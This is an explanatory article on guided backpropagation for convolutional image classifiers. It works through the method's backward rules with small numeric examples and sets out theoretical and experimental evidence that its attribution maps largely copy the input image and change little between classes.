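# Guided backpropagation for convolutional networks: are its attribution maps readable, faithful and predictable?

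## How guided backpropagation works and what is asked of it

Guided backpropagation is a technique for showing which parts of an image mattered to a convolutional neural network, the type used for most image recognition in the 2010s. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* to see which patterns activate the inner units of a network they had designed. Other researchers soon used it for the more ambitious task of explaining why a network gives a particular answer. The method produces an attribution map, a picture that assigns each input pixel a value meant to show its part in the network's output. The maps are sharp, and a viewer can usually recognize the object at a glance. Researchers dispute whether the maps reveal much about the network or mostly reproduce the photograph.

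### From pixels to a logit

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard design. Each layer slides a set of filters over the output of the layer below. A filter is a small grid of weights, 7 by 7 pixels in the first layer of that paper's network. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is large where the input resembles the filter's pattern. A function called the ReLU then keeps positive results and sets negative ones to zero. A unit (one filter at one position, with its ReLU) is active if its output is above zero. Some layers then apply max-pooling, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The final layer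 computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities.

Experiments on guided backpropagation often use two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. VGG-16 has 16 layers of weights and uses 3-by-3 filters throughout. ResNet-50 has 50 layers and adds shortcuts that carry the input of a block of layers directly to its output. Researchers usually train both on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose competition version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

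Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe an attribution as a list of numbers that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the input features (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The most direct candidate is the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed for image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their argument starts from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit at that image.

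Backpropagation computes these derivatives using the chain rule. It starts at the logit and works back through the layers, multiplying the signal from above by the local slope at each step. Training uses the same procedure to find derivatives with respect to the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels are the variables. A single backward pass gives the whole gradient map. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the three colour channels of each pixel. They used logits because a class's probability can rise merely because other classes' scores fall.

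The gradient map carried some information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used it to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, with a network trained only on class labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. But gradient maps are noisy, and on many images they look like scattered dots. Guided backpropagation later became popular largely because people wanted more readable maps.

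### Three backward rules

DeconvNet, an earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus, also sends a signal from a unit back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues compared it with backpropagation layer by layer and found that the two treat convolutions and max-pooling the same way and differ only at the ReLU. Guided backpropagation also differs from both at the ReLU.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) uses a notation that covers all three. Let y be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, R the signal that reaches that ReLU from above on the backward pass, and T the signal that continues downwards.

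| Method | Signal passed down | What the rule discards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | T = R if y > 0, otherwise 0 | Every signal at an inactive unit |
| DeconvNet | T = R if R > 0, otherwise 0 | Every negative signal, whether or not the unit was active |
| Guided backpropagation | T = R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 | Every signal at an inactive unit, and every negative signal |

The condition on y follows from calculus. An inactive unit outputs zero and still does after a tiny change in the image, so no pixel can affect the logit through it. The condition on R, the backward ReLU, doesn't follow from calculus. A negative R means that more activity in the unit would lower the logit, and the backward ReLU discards that information. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge in the caption to their diagram that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation compute only "an imputed version" of the gradient,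 not the true one.

A network with two input pixels and three hidden units shows the difference. The hidden units have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −3). For the input x = (2, 1), their weighted sums are 2, 1 and −1, which the ReLU turns into activations of 2, 1 and 0. The output weights for class A are (1, −1, 1), so the logit is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1.

In the backward pass, the hidden units receive the output weights 1, −1 and 1 as signals. The gradient rule sets the third signal to zero because the third unit is inactive, so the map is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). DeconvNet sets the second signal to zero because it is negative, but keeps the third even though its unit is inactive, which gives (1, 0) + (1, −3) = (2, −3). Guided backpropagation sets both the second and third signals to zero, which gives (1, 0).

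The second pixel counts against class A. Raising it from 1 to 1.1 lowers the logit from 1 to 0.9, and setting it to 0 raises the logit to 4, because the third unit then switches on. Yet the guided backpropagation map gives this pixel a zero, the same value as a pixel that has no effect. The gradient map has the right sign, but it is accurate only for small changes. Its slope of −1 predicts a logit of 2 when the pixel is set to 0, which is half the actual value.

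The backward ReLU removes negative signals at units, but a pixel can still have a negative value because filters contain negative weights, as the −3 in the DeconvNet map shows. In a network with several layers of ReLUs, guided backpropagation also discards some evidence for a class. Suppose one unit lowers the logit and a unit beneath it suppresses that unit. The lower unit indirectly raises the logit, so the true gradient along this path is positive, but guided backpropagation sets the signal to zero at the upper unit, so it never reaches the lower one.

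Captum, a software library for PyTorch networks, implements the rules almost literally. For guided backpropagation, it computes the true gradient at each ReLU and sets negative values to zero. For DeconvNet, it instead sets negative values to zero directly in the signal from the layer above. Its documentation warns that the override fails where the network calls ReLU as a function instead of using a separate module. Those ReLUs keep the ordinary gradient, so a map labelled guided backpropagation can be partly or wholly a gradient map.

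### A tool for inspecting features

Guided backpropagation grew out of work by Zeiler and Fergus, who wanted to know what pattern in an image excites a given unit deep in a network, not to justify the network's decisions. Their procedure runs an image forward, sets every activation in the chosen layer to zero except one, and projects that one back to the pixels with flipped versions of the same filters. Max-pooling keeps the largest value but loses its position, so the forward pass records the position of each maximum in variables called switches, and the backward pass uses them to put the values back in place. They also applied a ReLU on the backward pass, for a reason unrelated to derivatives. Activations on the forward pass are never negative, so they wanted the reconstructed ones to be non-negative too.

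The pictures were useful in practice. One group of image patches excited the same set of units but seemed to have little in common, until the projections showed that the units were responding to the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also visualized the first two layers of the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition and found flaws there. They improved its accuracy by shrinking the first-layer filters from 11 to 7 pixels and moving them in smaller steps.

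In most of their paper, Springenberg and colleagues study which parts of a convolutional network are necessary. They find that max-pooling often is not, and replace it with convolutional layers whose filters move two pixels at a time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one such network had an error rate of 9.08%, compared with 9.74% for the max-pooling network they derived it from. A 12-layer version for ImageNet came within half a percentage point of the error rate of a well-known network with six times as many weights.

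They then tried to look inside this network with DeconvNet, but without max-pooling the network had no switches for DeconvNet to use. This did little harm for the lower layers, but for the higher layers DeconvNet no longer gave sharp, recognizable structure. Their explanation was that a unit high in the network responds to many variants of a pattern, so no single picture can be reconstructed unless the backward pass has some information about the particular image. Guided backpropagation takes that information from the record of which ReLUs were active. It also keeps DeconvNet's backward ReLU, which blocks signals from units that would reduce the activation under study. This is a sensible choice for the original purpose, since someone who asks what excites a unit can reasonably leave out what inhibits it.

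To supply the switches that DeconvNet uses, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the two-pixel steps with max-pooling after training, then compared the three backward rules on the highest layers. Guided backpropagation gave clean images with and without switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. Because pooling added after training might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, they ran a control on a network trained with max-pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again looked cleaner. The evidence in these comparisons is pictures, without measurements, and none of them tests whether the pixels in the picture drive the unit. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, describes this reliance on pictures as a major limitation of visualization research in general, because the interpretation is subjective and typically rests on visual inspection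 by the people who invented the method.

### From features to decisions

Using guided backpropagation to explain a network's decisions takes only a tiny technical change, which is to start the backward pass at a logit instead of a hidden unit. Springenberg and colleagues had already shown pictures for the layer just before the softmax. The new part was the claim that such a picture explains the network's decision.

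Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) made the new claim explicitly in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*. They studied a network that answers questions about photographs and asked why it "predicts what it does". They justified their approach with the linear approximation that Simonyan and colleagues had used, in which a derivative gives the effect of a pixel on the output. This argument holds only for the true derivative, and guided backpropagation computes a modified one. They were at least partly aware of this gap, since they put "gradients" in quotation marks and remarked that the method does give true gradients on the text side of the network, which typically contains no ReLUs.

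They also compared the maps with human attention, using 1,374 pairs of question and image for which other researchers had recorded which regions of a blurred picture people chose to sharpen to answer the question. The rank correlation with these human maps was 0.292 for guided backpropagation and 0.173 for maps made by covering parts of the image with a grey patch and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. The correlation between the human maps themselves was 0.623. Guided backpropagation therefore resembled human attention more closely than a method that measured the effect of each region directly. That could mean that it gives the better explanation, or that human maps and guided backpropagation maps both highlight conspicuous objects.

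In the same year, *Grad-CAM* (2016) multiplied the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, by a coarse heatmap that shows which region supports a chosen class. In the result, called Guided Grad-CAM, the heatmap supplies the class and guided backpropagation supplies the fine detail. Software then made it routine to use guided backpropagation for explanation. The example in Captum's documentation computes guided backpropagation scores "for class 3", and deel-ai's *Guided Backpropagation*, a documentation page for another toolkit, describes the method as one of the first attribution methods.

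Recent studies still use guided backpropagation. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) classes it as modified backpropagation, a family of attribution methods that replace the true gradient rule with another backward rule, and shows its maps for a ResNet-50. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to electrocardiograms to interpret the logit of a classifier for a heart rhythm disorder. The study writes the map as the derivative of the logit with respect to the signal but then changes the rule for computing it, so the result is no longer the derivative shown in the equation.

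### Lucidity, faithfulness and predictability

Researchers have used guided backpropagation for a decade without settling what its maps mean. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) acknowledge that modified backward rules make maps easier to interpret than the original gradients, but say that these methods lack a solid theoretical foundation. Whether a map is easy to interpret and whether the method has a solid theoretical foundation are separate questions that need separate standards.

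Lucidity is how easily a person can understand an attribution map. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how closely the map reflects what the network used to reach its output. Predictability, which later work proposed, is how well users can forecast how the attribution method will behave. A method is predictable if users can say in advance whether the map will change when they ask about another class or retrain the network, even if they understand little about the network.

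An explanation can be readable and predictable without being faithful. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) uses as a reference point the trivial explanation that returns the original photograph as the map, which is easy to understand but gives no insight into the model. It is also perfectly predictable, since anyone can say what the next map will be. Writing out every function that the network applies to the image would be wholly faithful but, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out, of no use to a human.

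A map can also be correct as a derivative and still be unpredictable. In the two-pixel network, dimming the second pixel from 0.7 to 0.6 switches on the third unit, and the gradient map jumps from (1, −1) to (2, −4). Both gradient maps are exact where they apply, but a user who sees only two nearly identical images could not predict the jump. The guided map also jumps, from (1, 0) to (2, −3).

The most harmful confusion is to assume that a readable map is also faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* about language models, but their argument also applies to images. They contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Plausibility is close to readability but not the same, since a map that clearly marks an empty patch of sky is easy to read but may convince nobody. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example,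 a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not match how the model works. They suggest that this may be worse than any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness, because the judge will act on the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human opinion of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better user performance with the explanation doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, although every map was false. By this reasoning, the correlation of 0.292 that Goyal and colleagues reported is evidence about plausibility,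 but it doesn't show whether the network used the highlighted pixels.

Researchers have no single agreed test of faithfulness. Comparing methods with one another does not help much. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method makes its own assumptions about what importance means. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against yes-or-no verdicts, because an explanation is an approximation and loses something by definition, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

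### Measuring whether a map changes

One measurable part of faithfulness is class sensitivity, which is how much the map changes when we explain a different class. Suppose the two-pixel network has a second class, B, with output weights (1, −5, −2). Class B has a logit of −3, compared with 1 for class A, and its gradient map is (1, −5). Its guided map is (1, 0), the same as class A's. Some overlap between the maps of different classes is harmless, since two breeds of dog may well depend on the same pixels, but it is suspicious when the classes are unrelated.

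The measured difference between two maps depends on the similarity measure used. Nie and colleagues use the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values, on maps scaled to a common range. Cosine similarity treats each map as an arrow in a space with one dimension per pixel and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Multiplying every pixel value in a map by the same positive number doesn't change it. A map's input alignment is its cosine similarity to the input image. For class A in the two-pixel network, the input alignment is about 0.89 for guided backpropagation, 0.32 for the gradient map and 0.12 for DeconvNet. This example is too small to show how real networks behave, but Nie and colleagues derived a similar tendency mathematically for guided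 backpropagation.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses several other measures. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by value and measures how well the two rankings agree. SSIM, the structural similarity of two images, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small matching windows and gives 1 for identical images. Another measure correlates histograms of gradients, here meaning changes in brightness within the image, so it responds to the direction of edges. The paper acknowledges that how to quantify human visual perception remains an open research question. It also computes the rank correlation on both the original maps and their absolute values, and the two results can contradict each other completely. For example, a map and its exact negative score −1 on the original values and 1 on the absolute values, even though every pixel that counts for the class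 in one map counts against it in the other.

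## Mathematical analysis: why the maps resemble the input image

A guided backpropagation map usually looks like a line drawing of the photograph it explains. In 2018, Nie and colleagues argued that this is because the backward rule itself copies the image, even in an untrained network. If so, the resemblance is not evidence that the network attends to outlines. They proved the copying for a network with random weights, but relied on experiments and a looser argument for trained networks.

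Two years earlier, Mahendran and Vedaldi had found signs of the same thing in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They treated the gradient map, DeconvNet and a hybrid much like guided backpropagation as versions of one procedure. It runs from a chosen unit back to the pixels, using records of which ReLUs were active in the forward pass and which position held the maximum in each pooling window. They tested eight variants on a photograph of a trilobite, and only those with a ReLU in the backward pass recovered the image's edges. They then kept the records fixed and started from a different unit, or from a random mixture of all units. When the starting point was deep in the network, this barely changed the map. Most of the map's content therefore came from the records, which depend on the image, rather than from the unit under study.

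### A network that has learned nothing

The theorem of Nie and colleagues concerns about the simplest convolutional network that has a ReLU. It has an input layer, one convolutional layer with N filters, and a final layer that adds up the results to give the logits. Let x be the image, written as a list of pixel values and scaled to length 1. Each filter wᵢ has p weights and reads the image in small patches yⱼ of p values each. The logit for class k is

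fₖ(x) = Σⱼ Σᵢ vᵢⱼₖ · ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

Here wᵢ · yⱼ is the weighted sum that filter i computes at position j, and vᵢⱼₖ is the output weight that connects this unit to class k. Nie and colleagues draw all filter and output weights independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation c.

Working backwards through this network, all three methods give a map of the same form:

mapₖ(x) = (1/Z) Σⱼ Pⱼ [ Σᵢ h(vᵢⱼₖ) · aᵢⱼ · wᵢ ]

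Pⱼ puts a patch back in its place in the image, and Z only rescales the result. The factor aᵢⱼ is always 1 for DeconvNet. For guided backpropagation and the gradient map, it is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. The function h is the backward ReLU for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. For the gradient map, h leaves the output weight unchanged.

Every map is therefore a sum of filters placed over the image, each multiplied by its output weight. The theorem shows that if N is large enough, the guided backpropagation map is approximately x itself, whichever class k we explain, even though the filters are random. A companion theorem shows that the gradient and DeconvNet maps are approximately Gaussian noise.

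A random network can't distinguish a cat from a car, and its logits depend haphazardly on the pixels. A faithful map of this network should therefore look noisy, as the gradient map does. A map that shows a clean picture of a cat misleads the viewer about the network.

### Why random filters add up to the image

The proof begins with a single patch y. When there are many filters, the sum over them is close to N times the average of h(v) · a · w over random draws. The output weight v and the filter w are independent, so this average equals the average of h(v) times the average of a · w.

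In guided backpropagation, h sets the negative half of the bell curve to zero and keeps the positive half, so the average of h(v) is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. The gradient map keeps both halves, which average to zero and leave only random fluctuation.

For a · w, split the filter into a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. The unit is active exactly when the part along the patch is positive. The part at right angles has no bearing on activity, so it is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and it averages to zero. The part along the patch averages to c/√(2π), because inactive units contribute nothing and active ones always contribute a positive amount. The average of a · w is therefore a small copy of the patch:

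average of a · w = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch, the square root of its summed squared values. In DeconvNet, a is always 1, so filters that point away from the patch cancel those that point towards it, and this average is zero. Of the three methods, only guided backpropagation has two non-zero averages to multiply. The forward record of active units selects filters that resemble the patch, and the backward ReLU stops them from cancelling one another.

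The last step is to add the patches back together. If all patches have the same length, and we ignore the border of the image, each pixel receives the same number of contributions and the total is proportional to x. In real photographs, patches differ in length. Since the formula divides each patch by its own length, the map brightens dim regions relative to bright ones, so even the idealized result is a copy of the image with its contrast evened out. The result doesn't depend on the class k, because k entered only through the output weights, and the average of their positive parts is the same for every class.

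The argument uses the Gaussian distribution of the filters mainly because that distribution favours no direction. Zheng and colleagues later proved a similar result for any filter weights whose distribution has this property.

### The same argument with eight arrows

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the geometry with an image of two values and eight hidden units, so we can draw the image and each unit's weight vector as arrows in a plane. Suppose the eight weight vectors have length 1 and are 45 degrees apart, starting at 0 degrees, and the image x points at 22.5 degrees. A unit is active if its arrow lies within 90 degrees of x, so the active units are those at −45, 0, 45 and 90 degrees.

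Let class A give these four units the output weights −1, +1, −1 and +1, and let class B give them the opposite signs. The gradient for class A is

−(0.71, −0.71) + (1, 0) − (0.71, 0.71) + (0, 1) = (−0.41, 1)

which points at 112.5 degrees, exactly at right angles to x. The gradient for class B is (0.41, −1), the reverse. Guided backpropagation keeps only the arrows with a positive output weight. For class A these are the arrows at 0 and 90 degrees, with the sum (1, 1). For class B they are the arrows at −45 and 45 degrees, with the sum (1.41, 0).

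| Map | Direction for class A | Direction for class B | Cosine similarity to x | Cosine similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 112.5° | −67.5° | 0 for both | −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 45° | 0° | 0.92 for both | 0.71 |

The gradients of the two classes' logits point in opposite directions, yet their guided maps are 45 degrees apart and lie on either side of x. The class determines which active units' weight vectors are added up, but all of those vectors lean towards x. With only four vectors, the maps still differ by class, but with hundreds pointing in all directions, almost any random selection of the active ones would add up to something close to x.

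DeconvNet also adds arrows from the far side of the circle. If the signs for class A keep alternating all the way around, DeconvNet's map for that class is the sum of the arrows at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which is zero.

### How many filters the copy needs

The theorem holds only for a large number of filters, so its practical relevance depends on how many are needed. When N random vectors are averaged, the error in each of the p coordinates shrinks as 1/√N, so the total length of the error is about √(p/N). To keep this error below ε, the network needs about p/ε² filters. Nie and colleagues take the precise version of this estimate from the statistical literature, as an upper bound that omits some further factors.

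A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights. For an error of 0.1, the formula gives 27/0.01 = 2,700 filters, and Nie and colleagues estimate that the number needed is on the order of a thousand. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit reads the whole image, so p is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and the same error would require about 15 million hidden units. Nie and colleagues therefore name local connections, along with the backward ReLU, as a main cause of the sharp pictures.

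They tested the idea on a photograph of a tabby cat. Their random convolutional network had 256 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours and moving two pixels at a time. The guided backpropagation map showed the cat, while the gradient and DeconvNet maps were noise. For a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise.

Next, the researchers varied the sizes of the two networks. Guided maps improved with more filters and with more hidden units. But the fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still gave a worse picture than the convolutional network with 64 filters, even though they had shrunk the fully connected network's image to 64 by 64 pixels to save computation.

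The p/ε² formula does not fully explain that last result. The error depends on the ratio of N to p, which is nearly six for the fully connected network (70,000 hidden units for the 12,288 values in the shrunken image) but less than a half for the convolutional network (64 filters with 147 weights each). By this measure, the fully connected network should have done better. Overlap between patches probably makes up much of the difference. The 7-by-7 patches are two pixels apart, so each pixel lies in about 12 of them, and their errors partly cancel because each position has its own output weights. The convolutional network may also have benefited from a larger image, in which the eye can average over neighbouring pixels. Small filters therefore seem to help both by lowering p and by covering each pixel with many patches.

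The comparison also relies on visual inspection, as the original case for guided backpropagation did. That is less of a problem here because the claim is that a person can recognize the photograph in the map.

### Max-pooling and depth

DeconvNet produces noise in the simple random network, but it produced recognizable pictures in the trained networks that people used it on. Nie and colleagues attribute this difference to max-pooling.

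On the backward pass, max-pooling returns the signal only to the unit that supplied the largest value. An inactive unit outputs zero, which is less than the output of any active unit in its neighbourhood, so the signal nearly always goes back to an active unit. DeconvNet does not itself restrict the signal to active units, but max-pooling in effect adds this restriction, and the DeconvNet map then takes the same form as the guided backpropagation map. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to the random convolutional network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a picture of the cat, while the other two maps hardly changed.

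The match is only approximate. Where every unit in a neighbourhood is inactive, max-pooling still selects one, and DeconvNet passes a signal through it. In other neighbourhoods, active units that are not selected receive no signal. Adding enough filters makes the error for guided backpropagation arbitrarily small, but it does not remove these mismatches. Nie and colleagues suggest that they cause the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

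This account is consistent with Springenberg and colleagues' earlier report that DeconvNet failed in a network without max-pooling. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the pooling record adds little once the other components are present. When they discarded the record and put each value back in the centre of its neighbourhood, their hybrid still produced a clearly recognizable picture, arguably crisper than DeconvNet's with the record.

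The theorem is harder to extend to deeper networks, where the signals that reach the first hidden layer from above take the place of the output weights v. Nie and colleagues argue that in a random network these signals also behave like independent Gaussian draws with mean zero, so the theorem still applies. They reason that each unit in the second hidden layer sums so many inputs that no single weight determines whether the unit is active, so they treat the weight and the activity as independent.

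That approximation leaves out the effect that produces the image. A single weight makes its unit only slightly more likely to be active, but these small effects add up over many units. If we apply the theorem one layer higher, the signal that reaches the first hidden layer should lean towards that layer's activations, which are never negative. Zheng and colleagues point out that independence fails in deeper networks, but in their analysis this brings the map closer to the input, because the signal already resembles the activations.

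So the gap in the proof does not undermine its conclusion, which the experiment also supports. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the fine details of the photograph, while the gradient map was noise.

### From random to trained weights

Trained weights are not independent random draws, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Nie and colleagues instead use a two-part argument, which leads to what they call partial image recovery.

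The first part explains why some of the image disappears. Training moves the filters into a small region of the space of possible patterns, for example towards edges in the first layer. Patches that resemble no filter activate nothing, so they don't appear in the map. If all eight arrows in the example pointed between 0 and 90 degrees, an image at 225 degrees would activate no unit, and its map would be empty. Nie and colleagues call a region where inputs activate no unit a dead zone. Smooth patches probably fall into the dead zone of the first layer, and later convolutional layers remove patches with other patterns.

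The maps fit this analysis. In a trained VGG-16, the guided map resembles the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it, but guided backpropagation also removes some of the background. Maps for a trained ResNet-50 look similar except for a grid-like texture, which Nie and colleagues tentatively attribute to the network's shortcuts. Using partly trained networks, they found that the convolutional layers, not the fully connected ones, remove this background.

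The second part is meant to show why the class makes no difference to the map. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its convolutional ones. Nie and colleagues picked two units at random in the first of these layers and plotted histograms of the weights that lead into them. Both histograms were narrow bell curves, and they were nearly the same. They infer that the guided map of any unit in that layer is about the same filtered image, F(x). The guided map of a class is a sum of these unit maps with non-negative weights, so after rescaling it is also about F(x), whichever class is chosen.

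This is the weakest step in the analysis. Two units can have identical weight histograms and still respond to quite different things, because a histogram shows how often each weight value occurs but not which input it belongs to. The step depends on the differences between units averaging out, as they do in the random network, and histograms from two units out of 4,096 cannot establish that.

Experiments that change the class or remove the backward ReLU give better evidence for the conclusion. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, did both in a trained VGG-16. The correlation between the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes was 0.99 for guided backpropagation. It was 0.44 after they let negative signals through, which turns the method back into the gradient map. Letting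 negative signals through also lowered the correlation in two related methods. The backward ReLU therefore has roughly the effect in a trained network that the theorem predicts for a random one.

Trained weights determine which patches survive, so F(x) contains information about which patterns the network detects, and a network can hardly base a decision on patterns it doesn't detect. But F(x) doesn't show whether a pattern counted for the chosen class, against it or not at all. Nie and colleagues' argument supports this limitation, but not their stronger claim that the maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions.

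### How later layers lose their influence

In 2020 Leon Sixt, whom Nie and colleagues thank for finding an error in the proof of their theorem, worked with Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf on an analysis that doesn't need random weights. They studied a wide range of modified backpropagation methods and asked whether the later layers of a network, where it combines features into classes, have any influence on the map.

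The theorem applies most directly to layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. This method starts with the logit and shares it out among the units of the layer below, then shares out each of those portions in turn until it reaches the pixels. One popular version, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions. If z⁺ᵢⱼ is the positive part of what unit i contributed to unit j, then unit i receives the fraction

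z⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₘ z⁺ₘⱼ

of whatever unit j had to share. These fractions are never negative. A step down through one layer therefore multiplies the signal by a matrix of non-negative numbers, and the whole backward pass multiplies it by a long product of such matrices.

As Zheng and colleagues summarize the result, a long enough product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix. Such a matrix maps every input to a multiple of one fixed vector, so the input can change the output's length but not its direction.

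We can see this with the two-by-two matrix whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying it by two signals at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine similarity is 0.8. A second multiplication gives (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a cosine of 0.976, and a third gives (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a cosine of 0.997. After three layers, the direction of the output barely depends on which signal went in. If we change one sign so that the rows are (2, −1) and (1, 2), the matrix rotates and stretches the signals, and they stay at right angles however many times we multiply.

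Besides having no negative entries, the matrices have to mix their inputs. An identity matrix has no negative entries, but it returns its input unchanged, so a stack of them would never mix the signals. Layers of real networks normally mix their inputs a great deal.

For an attribution map, convergence means that the layers near the input determine the map's pattern and the layers near the output only make it brighter or dimmer. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which removes the difference in brightness. The displayed map then stays the same when a different class is chosen or the final layers are randomized. The theorem covers LRP with the z⁺ rule and other methods that use this rule, such as Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation.

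The rank-1 theorem allows trained weights but does not cover guided backpropagation. Its convergence argument requires non-negative matrices. The backward ReLU in guided backpropagation makes the signals non-negative, but the next step multiplies them by filters that still contain negative weights. The backward ReLU is also not a matrix multiplication. Which signals it removes depends on the signals themselves, so no single product of matrices describes the backward pass for every class. The theorem of Nie and colleagues does cover guided backpropagation, but it requires random weights and does not cover LRP. Sarpong and Commey therefore list the insensitivity of guided backpropagation to a network's weights as an empirical finding, not a theorem.

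To test methods that the theorem doesn't cover, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They sent two random signals backwards from the same late layer and computed the cosine similarity between them at each earlier layer. If the similarity approaches 1, the layers below have erased the difference in direction, so the layers above the starting layer can't affect the direction of the map. They concluded that seven of the eight methods they examined, including guided backpropagation, produce maps that are independent of the weights in later layers. The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference image.

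Two long, independent Gaussian signals have a cosine similarity near 0. Setting the negative values in both to zero raises the similarity to 1/π, or about 0.32, because both signals then have a positive average. One backward ReLU is therefore enough to make unrelated signals partly alike, and a deep network has many, which makes the result for guided backpropagation less surprising. In the example with eight arrows, the same step raised the similarity between the two classes from −1 to 0.71.

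The maps are not fully independent of the top layers, though. Zheng and colleagues found that deleting most of the weights in those layers spoiled the maps much more than replacing the weights with random ones. Random weights leave the copying mechanism intact, so randomization may be too weak a test of whether the top layers matter.

### What a random network can stand for

If a trained network's guided map shows a clear outline of a dog, the results on random networks imply that an untrained network of the same design would produce the outline too. This is enough to rule out the outline as evidence that the trained network has learned what dogs look like.

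Guided backpropagation's failure to distinguish classes is a real failure for random networks too, because different changes to the image still raise different logits. Gradient maps reflect these differences but guided maps don't, so guided backpropagation is unfaithful to at least some networks.

The theorem does not quantify how unfaithful guided backpropagation is to a particular trained network. Zheng and colleagues found that guided maps have a clearly lower input alignment in a trained VGG-16 than in a random one. Some of this difference arises because the trained filters remove background, so the maps contain some information about the network.

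Earlier work gives some support for using random filters as a model of trained networks. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reviews studies in which networks with random filters classified images surprisingly well and allowed good reconstructions of their input. It also describes a proof that random Gaussian filters preserve distances between images. The researchers who proved this argued that training mainly adjusts the boundaries between classes. If they are right, a random network is a fair model of how image content passes through the layers but a poor model of how the network separates classes, which is what people want a class map to explain.

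In more recent measurements, convolutional layers with random weights also kept about as much of their input as trained ones, and often slightly more. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple linear decoder to reconstruct each layer's input patches from its output, then repeated the procedure with random weights in the layer. Their score is the share of the variation in the patches that the decoder recovers. Averaged over layers, trained weights scored 0.029 lower than random ones in VGG-16 and 0.003 lower in ResNet-50, a difference too small to mean much. The largest gap was 0.103, in AlexNet, an older network.

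The small totals combine larger changes in opposite directions. In ResNet-50, giving a random layer the directions that the trained layer responds to raised the score by 0.035. Matching how strongly the trained layer responds along those directions lowered the score by 0.021, and matching how often its units are active lowered it by 0.022. The last change lowered the average score in all 13 networks that Spiridonov and colleagues examined, four of them trained on small images. This fits the idea of dead zones, since a unit that is seldom active passes on little about most patches. The scores are only indirect evidence about attribution maps, because they describe the forward pass and the random layer still received its input from trained layers below.

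The theory also overstates how well the gradient map distinguishes classes. In a random network, the gradient maps of two classes are unrelated noise. In the trained VGG-16, however, Khakzar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between the gradient maps of the highest- and lowest-scoring classes, and on many images the two maps looked alike. Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported in 2016 that gradient maps picked out whatever object stood in the foreground, even when the unit for another class was chosen. The gradient and guided backpropagation both use the forward record of active units, and in a trained network that record seems to shape the gradient map as well.

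## Experiments that change the class or the image

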